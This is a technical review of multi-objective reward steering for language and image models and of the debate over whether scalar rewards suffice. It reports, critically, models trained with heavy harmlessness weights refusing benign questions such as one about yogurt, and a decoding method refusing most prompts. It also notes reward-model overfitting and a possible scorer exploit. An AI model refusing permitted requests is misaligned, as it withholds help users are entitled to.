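Instead of training a separate model for every setting of the weights, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training only one per objective. All the models start from the same pretrained network. To get a trade-off in between, the user averages their parameters:

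θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_M θ_M, where the λs are at least 0 and add up to 1

Here M is the number of objectives, and θ₁ contains all the parameters of the first network. The averaged network runs as fast as a single model, but the method requires storing all M original networks.

A network halfway between two good ones could easily be useless. The method relies on this condition for every reward k:

R_k(θ(λ)) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_M R_k(θ_M)

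Rame and colleagues hypothesize that if one model scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and another scores the reverse, a network with weights halfway between theirs will score at least 5 on both. They call this a working hypothesis because it has no general proof. It depends on fine-tuning that leaves the networks close to their shared starting point, and it fails for networks trained from scratch.

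They tested it on LLaMA-7B, a language model, with one reward for complete summaries and another for factual ones. The averaged networks met the condition and traced almost the same front as models trained separately on mixtures of the two rewards. The area between the front and an ideal point, where lower is better, was slightly larger with averaging on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly smaller on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

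Averaging also worked for an image model with two rewards for different aesthetic tastes. Mixing in 10% or 20% of the second specialist even raised the score on the first reward, so the first specialist was not the best available model for its own reward.

Rame and colleagues argue that choosing a trade-off after training improves transparency. It lets people see which alternatives exist, but not the expected reward of a particular answer on each objective, because averaging parameters doesn't produce those estimates.

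### One language model that takes the weights as input

A weight-conditioned language model can read the weights from its prompt. Lee and colleagues begin each prompt with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. During training they vary the percentages and calculate the reward with the same weights. The usual aim is a high average over some distribution p of weights:

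maximise E[w · J(θ, w)], with w drawn from p

J(θ, w) is the list of average scores the model earns when its prompt contains the weights w.

The difficulty is choosing p. In tests by Lee and colleagues, practising mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness it made the front collapse, and practising nearer the extremes restored it. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore changes the distribution during training. In each round it samples some weights, measures how well the model serves them, and shifts the next samples towards those it serves worst:

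maximise over θ the minimum over α of E[w · J(θ, w)], with w drawn from Dir(α)

Dir(α) is a Dirichlet distribution over weights. The numbers in α determine whether the samples cluster around an even balance or near the extremes.

Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with rewarded soups, Bone Soups, Rewards-in-Context and Panacea. Bone Soups averages models that were each trained on an uneven mixture of rewards. Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt, and Panacea builds the reward weights into the network's layers. The table gives results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a set of mostly harmful requests, over 11 settings of the reward weights. Each score is the model's result under the weights it was given.

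| Method | Training, GPU hours | Average score | Score at the worst-served weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 0.976 | 0.293 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 1.124 | 0.407 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 0.828 | 0.024 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 0.766 | 0.315 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 1.320 | 0.760 |

Training a separate model for each of the 11 settings took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 hours per model. MAESTRO took about as long as one of these models to train, so it saves time by replacing 11 runs with one. Lee and colleagues state that MAESTRO matches or exceeds the separate models, but they show this only in plots. Their tables of results over five training runs omit the separate models, so the evidence for equal quality is weaker than the evidence for reduced GPU time.

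MAESTRO did less well at summarising Reddit posts, where its average score came third. When Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO, another method that puts weights in the prompt, changing the weights hardly changed the trade-off. The original researchers had reported a wide range of trade-offs after training a larger model for longer, so the failure may come from the shorter training and smaller model. All of these tests used Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, with answers of at most 128 tokens, so they don't show how well the methods would work on current models.

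There is good evidence that MAESTRO learned to follow the stated weights. After training on harmlessness and helpfulness, it could cover most of the range between humour and helpfulness when only the instruction in its prompt changed. Before this training, the model covered a range four to five times smaller with the same instructions.

### Sliders for images and video

Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoSlider*, feed the weights into an image model through a small added network. For each prompt and choice of weights, the model generates a group of images. The method standardises every reward within the group before it applies the weights:

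Aₘ = (rₘ − group average of rₘ) / (group standard deviation of rₘ)

The method turns each Aₘ into a separate training loss Lₘ and minimises the weighted sum w₁L₁ + … + w_M L_M, so a reward with a large numerical scale can't dominate the others.

Golan and colleagues trained one model to balance photorealism against a sketched look, another to balance following an editing instruction against preserving the original photo, and a third to choose between realistic and animated video. For the two image tasks they report hypervolume, which is higher when the results cover more of the possible trade-offs:

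| Method | Realism and sketch | Editing and preservation |
|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider, 5 settings | 0.870 | 0.574 |
| Five separately trained models | 0.435 | 0.516 |
| Rewritten prompts, 3 settings | 0.827 | 0.459 |
| Text guidance, 4 settings | not tested | 0.561 |

ParetoSlider did best on both tasks, and its advantage over the separate specialist models looks large on the first. Poor training of the specialists is a more likely explanation for this than a benefit from sharing one network. A well-trained specialist should do at least as well for its own weights as a model that has to serve every setting, but only two of the five specialists for realism and sketch produced results that no other specialist dominated.

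Simpler controls came close to ParetoSlider's hypervolume. Asking another language model to rewrite the prompt to emphasise realism, a sketched look or a blend of the two achieved 95% of it. ParetoSlider used five settings and the rewritten prompts only three, and extra settings can raise hypervolume but never lower it. For editing, text guidance, an existing control over how strictly the model follows the instruction, achieved 98%. The tables give no margins of error for these small differences, and the test used only 100 prompts. ParetoSlider's main advantage may be smoother control between the extremes, which its sample images show but hypervolume measures poorly.

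### Combining models or scores during generation

Developers can also leave the trained models alone and combine their outputs as they write. Multi-objective decoding, or MOD, runs one specialist model per objective and mixes their probabilities for the next token:

p(token) ∝ p₁(token)^w₁ × … × p_M(token)^w_M

Suppose the next token must be "Sure" or "Sorry". The helpful model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the harmless model gives 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, the combined probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Changing these weights requires no training, but every specialist model has to run for every token.

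Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, instead combine reward scores while the answer is still under construction. At each step, a small language model drafts seven possible continuations. Three specialists, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then score each draft. All three are lightly modified copies of one larger model, and specialist k bases its score on how much likelier it finds the draft than the unmodified model does:

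μₖ = (β/L) Σₜ [log pₖ(token t) − log p_base(token t)]

L is the number of tokens and β is a constant. Including L prevents a draft from gaining merely by being longer. The system standardises each specialist's scores across the seven drafts, multiplies them by the weights and adds them up. It then compares drafts in pairs, as in a tournament, and picks one with some randomness.

An operator can change the weights instantly and swap a specialist in 0.05 milliseconds, but generation is slow. Swiss-Knife produced 2.13 tokens per second, compared with 8.08 for MOD and 24.5 for the unmodified model. An answer of 300 tokens would take about 141 seconds instead of 12. The costs of the four approaches for M objectives fall in different places:

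| Approach | Training | Work during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging parameters | M models | one averaged model |
| Weights as input | one model | the same model |
| Mixing probabilities | M models | all M models for every token |
| Scoring drafts | M scorers | M scores for every draft |

Karmakar and colleagues tested Swiss-Knife with seven weight settings and 120 prompts per setting. Another language model judged the answers for quality, safety and honesty. Swiss-Knife had the highest combined score, 0.797. The unmodified model came second with 0.750, ahead of all four rival steering methods. MOD scored 0.474 because it refused two-thirds of the prompts. The rewarded soup gave safe but unhelpful answers when all the weight was on harmlessness, scoring 0.998 for safety and 0.408 for quality.

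Swiss-Knife's higher score doesn't mean that its weights work as controls. These are the honesty scores for all seven settings:

| Weight on honesty | Other weights | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all on helpfulness | 0.651 |
| 0 | all on harmlessness | 0.680 |
| 0 | half on each | 0.694 |
| 1/3 | one-third on each | 0.685 |
| 1/2 | half on helpfulness | 0.687 |
| 1/2 | half on harmlessness | 0.694 |
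| 1 | none | 0.649 |

The answers were least honest when the user asked only for honesty. Across all three objectives, the correlation between the requested weight and the resulting score was +0.21, which was not statistically significant. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that steering was weak and that seven settings are too few for a precise test.

The final selection step may be part of the reason. With the settings they used, a draft that is one standard deviation above average on both tournament rating and the specialists' combined score is only about 1.4 times as likely to win as an average draft. Each tournament comparison also gives fluency as much weight as the three named objectives combined, and fluency has no slider. The small drafting model writes the text, so the comparison with the larger unmodified model doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the scoring.

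Judged honesty fell by 0.246 when the researchers removed normalisation. They calculated that without it, equal weights would have given the honesty specialist only about 9% of the influence.

### Whether the labels match the behaviour

Even when a slider reliably changes a score, the score may not measure the quality it is named after. Lee and colleagues found an example in a popular harmlessness reward model. With a high weight on harmlessness, the language models they trained refused questions like "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model scored these refusals highly, but a second harmlessness model that was not used in training scored them low. A user who raised the harmlessness weight would have lost a useful answer without being any safer.

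The humour slider has a similar problem. The humour reward comes from a classifier that scores brief, casual replies higher than long explanations, and the prompt also includes an instruction to keep humorous answers brief. Helpful answers, however, are expected to be thorough. The trade-off between humour and helpfulness may therefore be partly a trade-off between short and long answers. Comparing answers of equal length would help separate the effect of humour from that of length.

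Reward models can also be strongly correlated, so that one slider moves several qualities. Lee and colleagues scored ordinary answers, written before any training on these rewards, and checked how often two reward models ranked a pair of answers the same way. On BeaverTails, the harmlessness and helpfulness models did so only 26% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Their scores had a correlation of −0.66, so raising one usually lowers the other. Some of that conflict is real, since a full answer to a dangerous request is harmful. But the yogurt example suggests that some of it comes from a scorer that rates refusals highly, and the correlation doesn't show how much.

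When two objectives barely conflict, moving a slider between them may change very little. With one pair of rewards for summaries, MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries at every setting. Separately trained models varied only slightly more, so MAESTRO was not the main cause of the lack of variation. A user who saw no change could not tell from the slider alone whether the model had failed to respond to the weights or one summary suited every setting.

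Testing a model with the same reward models used to train it can hide these faults. When Lee and colleagues rescored the same answers with different reward models, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the results for Rewards-in-Context fell sharply, apparently because it had overfitted to the reward models used in its training.

Golan and colleagues also used different evaluators for their main comparisons. However, one evaluator in the realism and sketch test, CLIPScore, was not fully independent because it had already helped to train the checkpoint they started from. They warn that a sketch reward might respond to any greyscale image, in which case the model would learn to remove colour instead of learning to draw. They also show that changing the sketch scorer changes the pictures even when the prompt and weights stay the same, so users can learn more about a slider's effect from the choice of scorer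 than from the slider's label.

An estimate of each score's uncertainty could help users spot unreliable scores, but the estimate needs checking too. Swiss-Knife bases its estimate on a specialist's confidence in each token. Karmakar and colleagues shuffled these estimates among the drafts in a separate test on harmlessness, and the results barely changed. They explain that confidence about the next token is a poor guide to whether the reward score is right. Displaying such an estimate beside a score would falsely reassure users.

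The main results for MAESTRO, ParetoSlider and Swiss-Knife come from automatic scorers. Swiss-Knife's judge is from the same model family, Qwen2.5, as the models it judged. A more direct test would be to show people unlabelled outputs from two slider settings and ask which is more harmless, more helpful or more like a sketch. Without such tests, these experiments can show that scores change, but not whether people would describe the change in the same words.

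### What a breakdown of the score explains

Suppose the chatbot refuses the yogurt question, and its developer displays two scores for the refusal, high for harmlessness and low for helpfulness. Together with the weights, these scores fully explain why the total is high, but not how the model arrived at the refusal. The reward models shaped the chatbot during training, but a finished model like MAESTRO doesn't use them when it generates an answer. The developer could score a person's answer with the same reward models and get the same kind of breakdown, which would reveal nothing about that person's reasoning.

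The value estimates from training don't fill this gap, because the finished model doesn't use them to choose tokens either. Pinterest's recommender, by contrast, uses its component values to pick each action.

Scoring drafts during generation comes closer to this. Swiss-Knife's scores help decide which of seven drafts is kept, so they explain part of the selection. A full account would also need the fluency scores, the tournament ratings and the random draw. The scores don't explain why the drafting model produced those seven drafts, and each specialist is a neural network that outputs a score with no explanation.

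### Letting users set the weights

All of these experiments used prepared prompts, and none tested the controls with users of a public product. A company offering these controls would have to limit their range, since an interface that accepts "Be 80% harmless" could also accept 0%. Rame and colleagues warn that personalised models may reinforce people's biases and narrow the information they see. They support personalisation within limits, which might be set by averaging only models trained on diverse, carefully inspected rewards.

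A single setting also has to cover very different requests. A user might want a high weight on harmlessness for questions about explosives and a low one for questions about yogurt. According to Lee and colleagues, *Preference Orchestrator* addresses this by predicting separate weights for each prompt. This could prevent some pointless refusals, but the trade-off would then depend on the predicted weights, which users could correct only if the product let them see and change them.

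## How much a scalar reward can do

Most reinforcement learning agents learn from a scalar reward and follow a single policy. If people could explain and adjust such an agent, they could often skip learning component values and computing sets of policies. Researchers disagree about how much a scalar reward can do, and the answer depends partly on what "scalar" means.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

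*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise a reward. For example, a squirrel that only tries to minimise its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff to protect them from thieves. The reward is a single number per step. Silver and colleagues write that this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they treat multi-objective learning as a special case that a general solution would also cover.

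Vamplew and colleagues wrote *Scalar reward is not enough* in reply. They accept that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation. But they argue that a weighted sum can't select every Pareto-optimal policy, and that some preferences can't be represented by any scalar. They add that an agent that observes only a scalar can't prepare for a change of goals or explain its trade-offs.

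They also reverse the claim about generality. A scalar reward is a vector with one component, so methods for vector rewards also work on scalar rewards, but not the other way around. This is correct, but a designer may be able to turn a vector reward into a scalar before training starts. In practice, it matters which goals that conversion preserves and whether people can still explain and revise the agent afterwards.

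One of Vamplew and colleagues' safety arguments has little to do with the form of the reward. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns 1 point for every round pebble it collects, and so learns to use tools, persuade people to help and perhaps build a pebble-collecting company. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI system consumes all available resources to make paperclips. The danger comes from what the pebble reward leaves out. A designer could add a penalty for harming people and still have a scalar reward, or forget about harm while writing a reward with ten components. Vamplew and colleagues reply that separate objectives are usually easier to specify than one number that covers everything. That is plausible, but a designer can also write the objectives separately and then add them up into a scalar reward.

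### What "scalar" can mean

A delivery company could build three quite different robots and describe each of them as having a scalar reward:

| Meaning of "scalar" | Example | What the company lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Components never recorded | Customers rate each trip from 1 to 5 stars, and the stars are the reward | Any record of speed or comfort |
| Components recorded but summed for training | The robot logs both, but learns from 0.5 × speed + 0.5 × comfort | Separate value estimates |
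| Training for one fixed weighting | The robot learns both component values, but only for policy B | Other policies to switch to |

The complaint that a scalar agent can't explain its trade-offs fits the star-rated robot best. Adikari and colleagues point out that the standard way of training on human feedback has the same problem, because it turns people's comparisons into a single reward that can mix several criteria together. An engineer could try to predict the stars from trip times and distances to pedestrians, but only if the robot logged those measurements, and the result would still be a guess about what the customers had in mind.

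If the components are on record, adding them up doesn't change which policy is best. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes that maximising a weighted sum with fixed weights is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with the summed reward. With equal weights, the robot that learns from the sum should therefore learn policy B, just like the robot that learns component values, but the two differ in what people can do with the policy afterwards.

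### Explaining an agent after training

If the company has trained its robot on the weighted sum of its reward components and wants to know why it crosses the market square, engineers can freeze the policy and learn a value for each component from the logged rewards. The update rule is drQ's, except that the next action always comes from the frozen policy. All the component values therefore describe the same behaviour, and their weighted sum is the policy's scalar value.

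With a simulator, engineers don't need to train a network. They can start the robot at the square, make it cross, let it follow its policy for the rest of the trip, and record the totals. Then they do the same for going round. If the comfort total has a standard deviation of 3 from trip to trip, 900 simulated trips give an average with a standard error of 3/√900 = 0.1, which is precise enough to detect a comfort gap of 5 points. Kim and colleagues' system for the water tanks works similarly.

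Decomposing the reward afterwards also doesn't change the original training, so it avoids the weaker performance and slower training that MacGlashan and colleagues ran into. But the engineers need enough data on actions the policy rarely chooses, or they can't tell what reward going round would have brought.

However, the new estimates describe what is likely to happen, which may differ from what the agent expected when it chose. Suppose the robot's scalar Q-values favour crossing by 2 points, but the new estimates are these:

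| Component | Crossing minus going round |
|---|---|
| Arrival time | +4 |
| Battery | +3 |
| Smoothness | +1 |
| Pedestrian comfort | −8 |
| Noise | −1 |
| Total | −1 |

If these estimates are right, crossing was a mistake, and the robot overrated it by 3 points. The engineers can't tell which component the robot misjudged, because it never estimated the components separately. A robot that chose its actions from component values might have shown a comfort gap of −5, and the engineers would have found the error by comparing that with −8. Engineers should therefore always check that the new component values add up to the Q-values the agent used.

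The same limit applies when an agent faces an unfamiliar situation. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damage to products. They want the system to detect its uncertainty and defer to people or shut down. A scalar agent could detect that its value estimate was uncertain, but it couldn't report whether the uncertainty was about the parrot's safety or the damage to products.

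None of this shows the operator the alternatives that helped people so much in the study by Sukkerd and colleagues. To show them, the company has to train more policies.

### Revising an agent by retraining

A company can still change the trade-off of a robot trained for one weighting by setting new weights and retraining it. The new policy may well suit those weights better than anything a weight-conditioned network would produce, because it is trained only for them. Hayes and colleagues object that retraining interrupts the service, while an agent with several policies can switch at once. But the robot can keep using the old policy during training, so the delay may only mean keeping the old trade-off a little longer.

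Whether a set of policies is worth computing in advance depends on how many revisions the company expects and how urgent they are. Let T be the cost of one training run, K the number of runs needed to compute the set, N the number of revisions and D the cost of each delay:

cost of retraining when needed = (N + 1)T + ND

cost of computing the set in advance = KT

The two are equal when N = (K − 1)T / (T + D). For the delivery robot, optimistic linear support needed five runs to find A, B and D and confirm that no weights required another policy. If a run costs $1,000 and delays cost nothing, the set breaks even at the fourth revision. If each delay costs $3,000, it breaks even at the first.

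The number of objectives affects K. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Sung, 2025) reports that most existing methods optimise two to four objectives, and that it is uncertain how well they scale beyond that. Park and Sung's method compresses the reward into fewer dimensions, and they tested it on a task with sixteen objectives. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that multi-objective methods typically need more computation as the number of reward functions grows. A company with sixteen objectives and one revision a year would probably do better to retrain.

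A weight-conditioned network can bring K down to about 1. Lee and colleagues trained a language model to follow weights in its prompt, and this took about as long as training a model with one fixed setting. With K that low, even one revision would justify training such a network, as long as it responds well to the new weights.

Retraining is also a poor fit when many people want different trade-offs at the same time, because N then grows with the number of users. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) learn a set of fair policies rather than one. They argue that methods that train one policy can balance the objectives fairly for fixed preferences, but that the result doesn't carry over to users with other preferences.

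The formula leaves out testing and the cost of switching policies. The company can test A, B and D before it needs them, but it can test a retrained policy only after the city has asked for the change. Having a set of policies doesn't remove the cost of switching between them. Hayes and colleagues describe governments that order military equipment years ahead. A truck may take a week to build and a submarine more than ten years, so a government that changes its plan pays penalties and retrains personnel even if it prepared the new plan in advance.

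There is little evidence about how often real operators revise a trade-off, and Pinterest's tests didn't measure what the company saves by avoiding retraining.

### Selecting policy C with a scalar reward

Policy C is the clearest example of a policy that a weighted sum can't select. This doesn't matter if the city looks only at averages, because alternating between B and D beats C on both components. But if every trip must have a comfort of at least 7, only C and D comply, and C is better because D has a speed of 0. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that preferences about the whole range of results, not just the average, are particularly important in applications such as autonomous driving.

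A scalar reward can select C if it doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Suppose the robot gets no reward during the trip. At the end, its reward is its total speed if its total comfort is at least 7, and 0 otherwise. A and B earn 0 because they miss the comfort minimum, D earns 0 because it has no speed, and C earns 3. An ordinary agent that maximises this reward will choose C. The designer has to know the city's rule but doesn't have to know that C exists.

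For this to work, the robot's state must include its running totals. Suppose it reaches the last street, where it can gain 1 point of comfort by yielding or 1 point of speed by hurrying. It should yield if its comfort total is 6, because that brings the total up to the minimum, and hurry if the total is already 8. A robot that observes only its position can't tell these two situations apart.

The reward doesn't have to wait until the end. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, describe a general way to spread it out, which is to pay the change in utility at every step:

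reward for a step = u(trip so far, including this step) − u(trip before this step)

For the city's rule, u is the speed so far if the comfort so far is at least 7, and 0 otherwise. A robot with a speed total of 2 earns 2 points when its comfort reaches 7, and a third when its speed total rises to 3. These rewards always add up to the utility of the whole trip. But the robot still earns nothing while its comfort rises from 0 to 6, which makes the task hard to learn.

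Adding running totals to the state also makes the task larger. If comfort comes in whole points from 0 to 10, each location becomes 11 states, or 121 if the state also includes speed on the same scale. Peng, Tian and Fain (2023), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences*, include time and accumulated reward in the state and give an algorithm that finds an approximately optimal policy when the utility function is smooth. The city's rule isn't smooth, because utility jumps when comfort reaches 7.

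A second difficulty appears when trips vary. Suppose another policy has a speed of 6 and meets the comfort minimum on 95% of trips. It earns 0.95 × 6 = 5.7 on average, so the robot would prefer it to C despite the violations. A penalty for each violation would make C the better choice only if it exceeded 54 points. If the other policy failed on only 1% of trips, the penalty would have to exceed 294. A designer who wants no violations therefore has to set the penalty high enough to rule out even policies that rarely fail.

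### Putting comfort first

Vamplew and colleagues' main example of a preference that no scalar can represent is a lexicographic one, which works like alphabetical order. Suppose the city always prefers the more comfortable policy and looks at speed only to break ties. It would rank the robot's policies D, C, B, E, A. If speed and comfort could take any value, no single score could reproduce such a ranking. But with only these five policies, a large weight on comfort is enough:

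score = 5 × comfort + speed

This gives D 50 points, C 38, B 37, E 31 and A 10, which is the city's order. The same method works for any finite list of policies, as long as the weight exceeds the largest possible loss of speed divided by the smallest difference in comfort. Here these are 10 and 1, so any weight above 10 is certain to work. A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, so some weight is large enough. The lexicographic objection therefore fails for choosing the best policy in such a task.

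Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a scalar reward can't express lexicographic preferences except in degenerate cases, such as when only one component matters. This seems to contradict the claim above, but they require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including those that act at random. Suppose a robot runs D on 61% of trips and A on the rest, so that it averages 3.9 for speed and 6.1 for comfort. The city prefers this mixture to B because its comfort is 0.1 higher. The score above ranks B higher, by 37 to 34.4, and the weight on comfort would have to exceed 31 to correct this. If the comfort advantage were only 0.01, the weight would have to exceed 301. As the advantage shrinks, the necessary weight grows without limit, so no single weight ranks every mixture correctly. But D still scores highest, because no mixture scores more than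 the best policy in it.

Large weights are also impractical. With a weight of 1,000 on comfort, an error of 0.01 in the estimated comfort counts for 10 points, as much as the robot's entire range of speed, so the agent would in effect ignore speed. The designer also rarely knows the smallest difference in comfort between policies, since a task with only 20 states and 3 actions has almost 3.5 billion deterministic policies. Methods that handle priorities directly avoid these problems, and research on such methods continues. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), for example, develops an axiomatic framework for lexicographic tasks.

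### When only the average counts

Now suppose the city wants the fastest robot whose average comfort over many trips is at least 7. The best plan is to run B on three trips out of four and D on the fourth, for an average speed of 5.25 and an average comfort of exactly 7. C has the same comfort but a speed of only 3.

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove that if a policy can choose its actions at random, the return vectors it can achieve form a convex set, with no dents like the one around C. Every Pareto-optimal policy is therefore best for some choice of weights, so a weighted sum may seem sufficient. This result contradicts what Lu and colleagues say researchers had believed for more than a decade.

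But the right weights don't single out the right mixture. At a weight of 4/11 on speed, B and D tie, so every mixture of them has the same score. An agent trained with these weights could end up with any of them, including B, which breaks the rule, and D, which always takes too long. With slightly more weight on speed it always learns B, and with slightly less it always learns D. Lu and colleagues point out that this is typical, since almost all weights lead to deterministic policies, although almost all Pareto-optimal results require random ones.

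Their remedy is to add a bonus for varied behaviour to every reward component. Suppose the robot chooses only between B and D, and p is the share of trips with B. If the bonus is α times the entropy of that choice (a measure that is highest when both options are equally likely), and w is the weight on speed, the best share is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(11w − 4)/α))

Without the bonus, p jumps from 0 to 1 as w passes 4/11. With α = 1, p rises smoothly, and a weight of 0.463 makes the robot choose B on about 75% of trips. Lu and colleagues built the CAPQL algorithm on this idea. The designer still has to find the right weight by trial and error. If E were also available, the bonus would make the robot choose it occasionally. A company that has stored B and D can calculate the mixture directly from their returns.

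Another option is to treat a month of 100 trips as one long episode. The state would include the monthly totals, and at the end the robot would receive a reward equal to its average speed if its average comfort was at least 7. The best plan is to run B 75 times and D 25 times. A scalar reward can express this rule about averages because the rule now applies to one episode, like the rule for single trips. The drawbacks are that the reward may arrive only after 100 deliveries and that the state has to keep track of them all.

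*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the limits of scalar rewards. It argues that a scalar reward can handle several goals, even when their weights change with the situation, because the situation can be part of the state. A scalar reward can therefore depend on hunger, which weakens one of Vamplew and colleagues' arguments from biology, that the brain can't be using a single objective because food is worth more to a hungry animal. The real obstacle, according to the paper, is goals with a constraint, such as gathering food while keeping risk below a set level. The best policy for such a goal may have to be random, whereas a scalar reward always has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic.

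### What the theorems rule out

The formal results on scalar rewards can seem to contradict each other because they use different definitions of a goal. The weakest definition is a single policy that the agent should follow. Skalse and Abate note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. For example, the company could give the robot 1 point whenever it does what C would do. This is of little use, since the company would already need to have C.

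A goal can also be a set of acceptable policies. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some such sets have no suitable reward if the reward may depend only on the current step. Two of their co-authors, Singh and Precup, also co-wrote *Reward is enough*. Suppose the robot should ring its bell at exactly one of two crossings, and it doesn't matter which. Its total reward is one amount for what it does at the first crossing plus another for what it does at the second, so:

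V(ring, silent) + V(silent, ring) = V(ring, ring) + V(silent, silent)

If both acceptable policies have the highest possible value v, the left side is 2v. The right side must also be 2v, and since neither of its values can exceed v, both must equal v. Any reward that makes the acceptable policies best therefore makes the other two best as well. The problem disappears if the state includes whether the robot has already rung its bell, just as running totals solve the problem with C.

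Abel and colleagues tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that, given a complete model of the environment, either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Even if a goal has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

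Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between uncertain outcomes, where an outcome is everything that happens up to some point. They ask which preferences a scalar reward can represent, and their answer is a list of five axioms. The first four are the standard conditions for expected utility:

- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers B to C and C to D also prefers B to D.
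- Independence: mixing two options equally with the same third option doesn't reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: if B is better than C and C is better than D, some mixture of B and D is exactly as good as C.

These four axioms guarantee a reward for each step, but that reward may depend on everything that happened before. Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that earlier steps don't change how the agent compares possible futures, except by making the difference between them count for less. A preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if a reward that depends only on the current step can represent it.

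The city's rule for single trips satisfies the first four axioms but breaks the fifth, because the value of more comfort depends on how much the robot already has, so running totals are enough to fix it. The rule about average comfort breaks independence. The city prefers C to B because B's comfort is too low. But if the robot runs D on half of its trips, using C for the other half gives an average of (1.5, 8.5), and using B gives (3.5, 8). Both are comfortable enough, so the city now prefers the mixture with B. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for tasks with constraints. No scalar reward for single trips can represent this preference, even one that depends on the robot's entire history. The month-long episode avoids the problem by changing what counts as an outcome.

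Skalse and Abate use the strictest definition, a ranking of all policies. They prove that if a scalar reward can reproduce the ranking without adding to the state, then some weighted sum of the components can too. Suppose the city ranks policies by their weaker component. B comes first with 6, then E with 5 and C with 3, while A and D tie at 0. A weighted sum gives A and D the same score only if the weights are equal, but then C ties with them too. So no scalar reward can reproduce this ranking without adding to the state, although B still scores highest under equal weights.

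They chose this definition because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex task, so a reward also has to rank the policies that training might produce instead. If the robot's training failed to find B or E, equal weights would give A the same score as C, though the city would much prefer C. This is a good reason to care about more than the best policy, but it is less clear that a reward must rank every policy correctly, including many that no training run would produce.

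Separate components can express more goals than a scalar can. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof of this by Miura, but note that each additional goal violates at least one axiom. Some of these goals are reasonable, such as the city's rule about average comfort. Completeness also fails for someone who finds A and D incomparable, but a set of policies at least lets that person see both before choosing. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to D and D to A, are harder to accommodate. Adikari and colleagues mention models for such preferences, but listing the return vectors would not help a person who has them, because they would prefer another policy to whichever of the three the robot ran.
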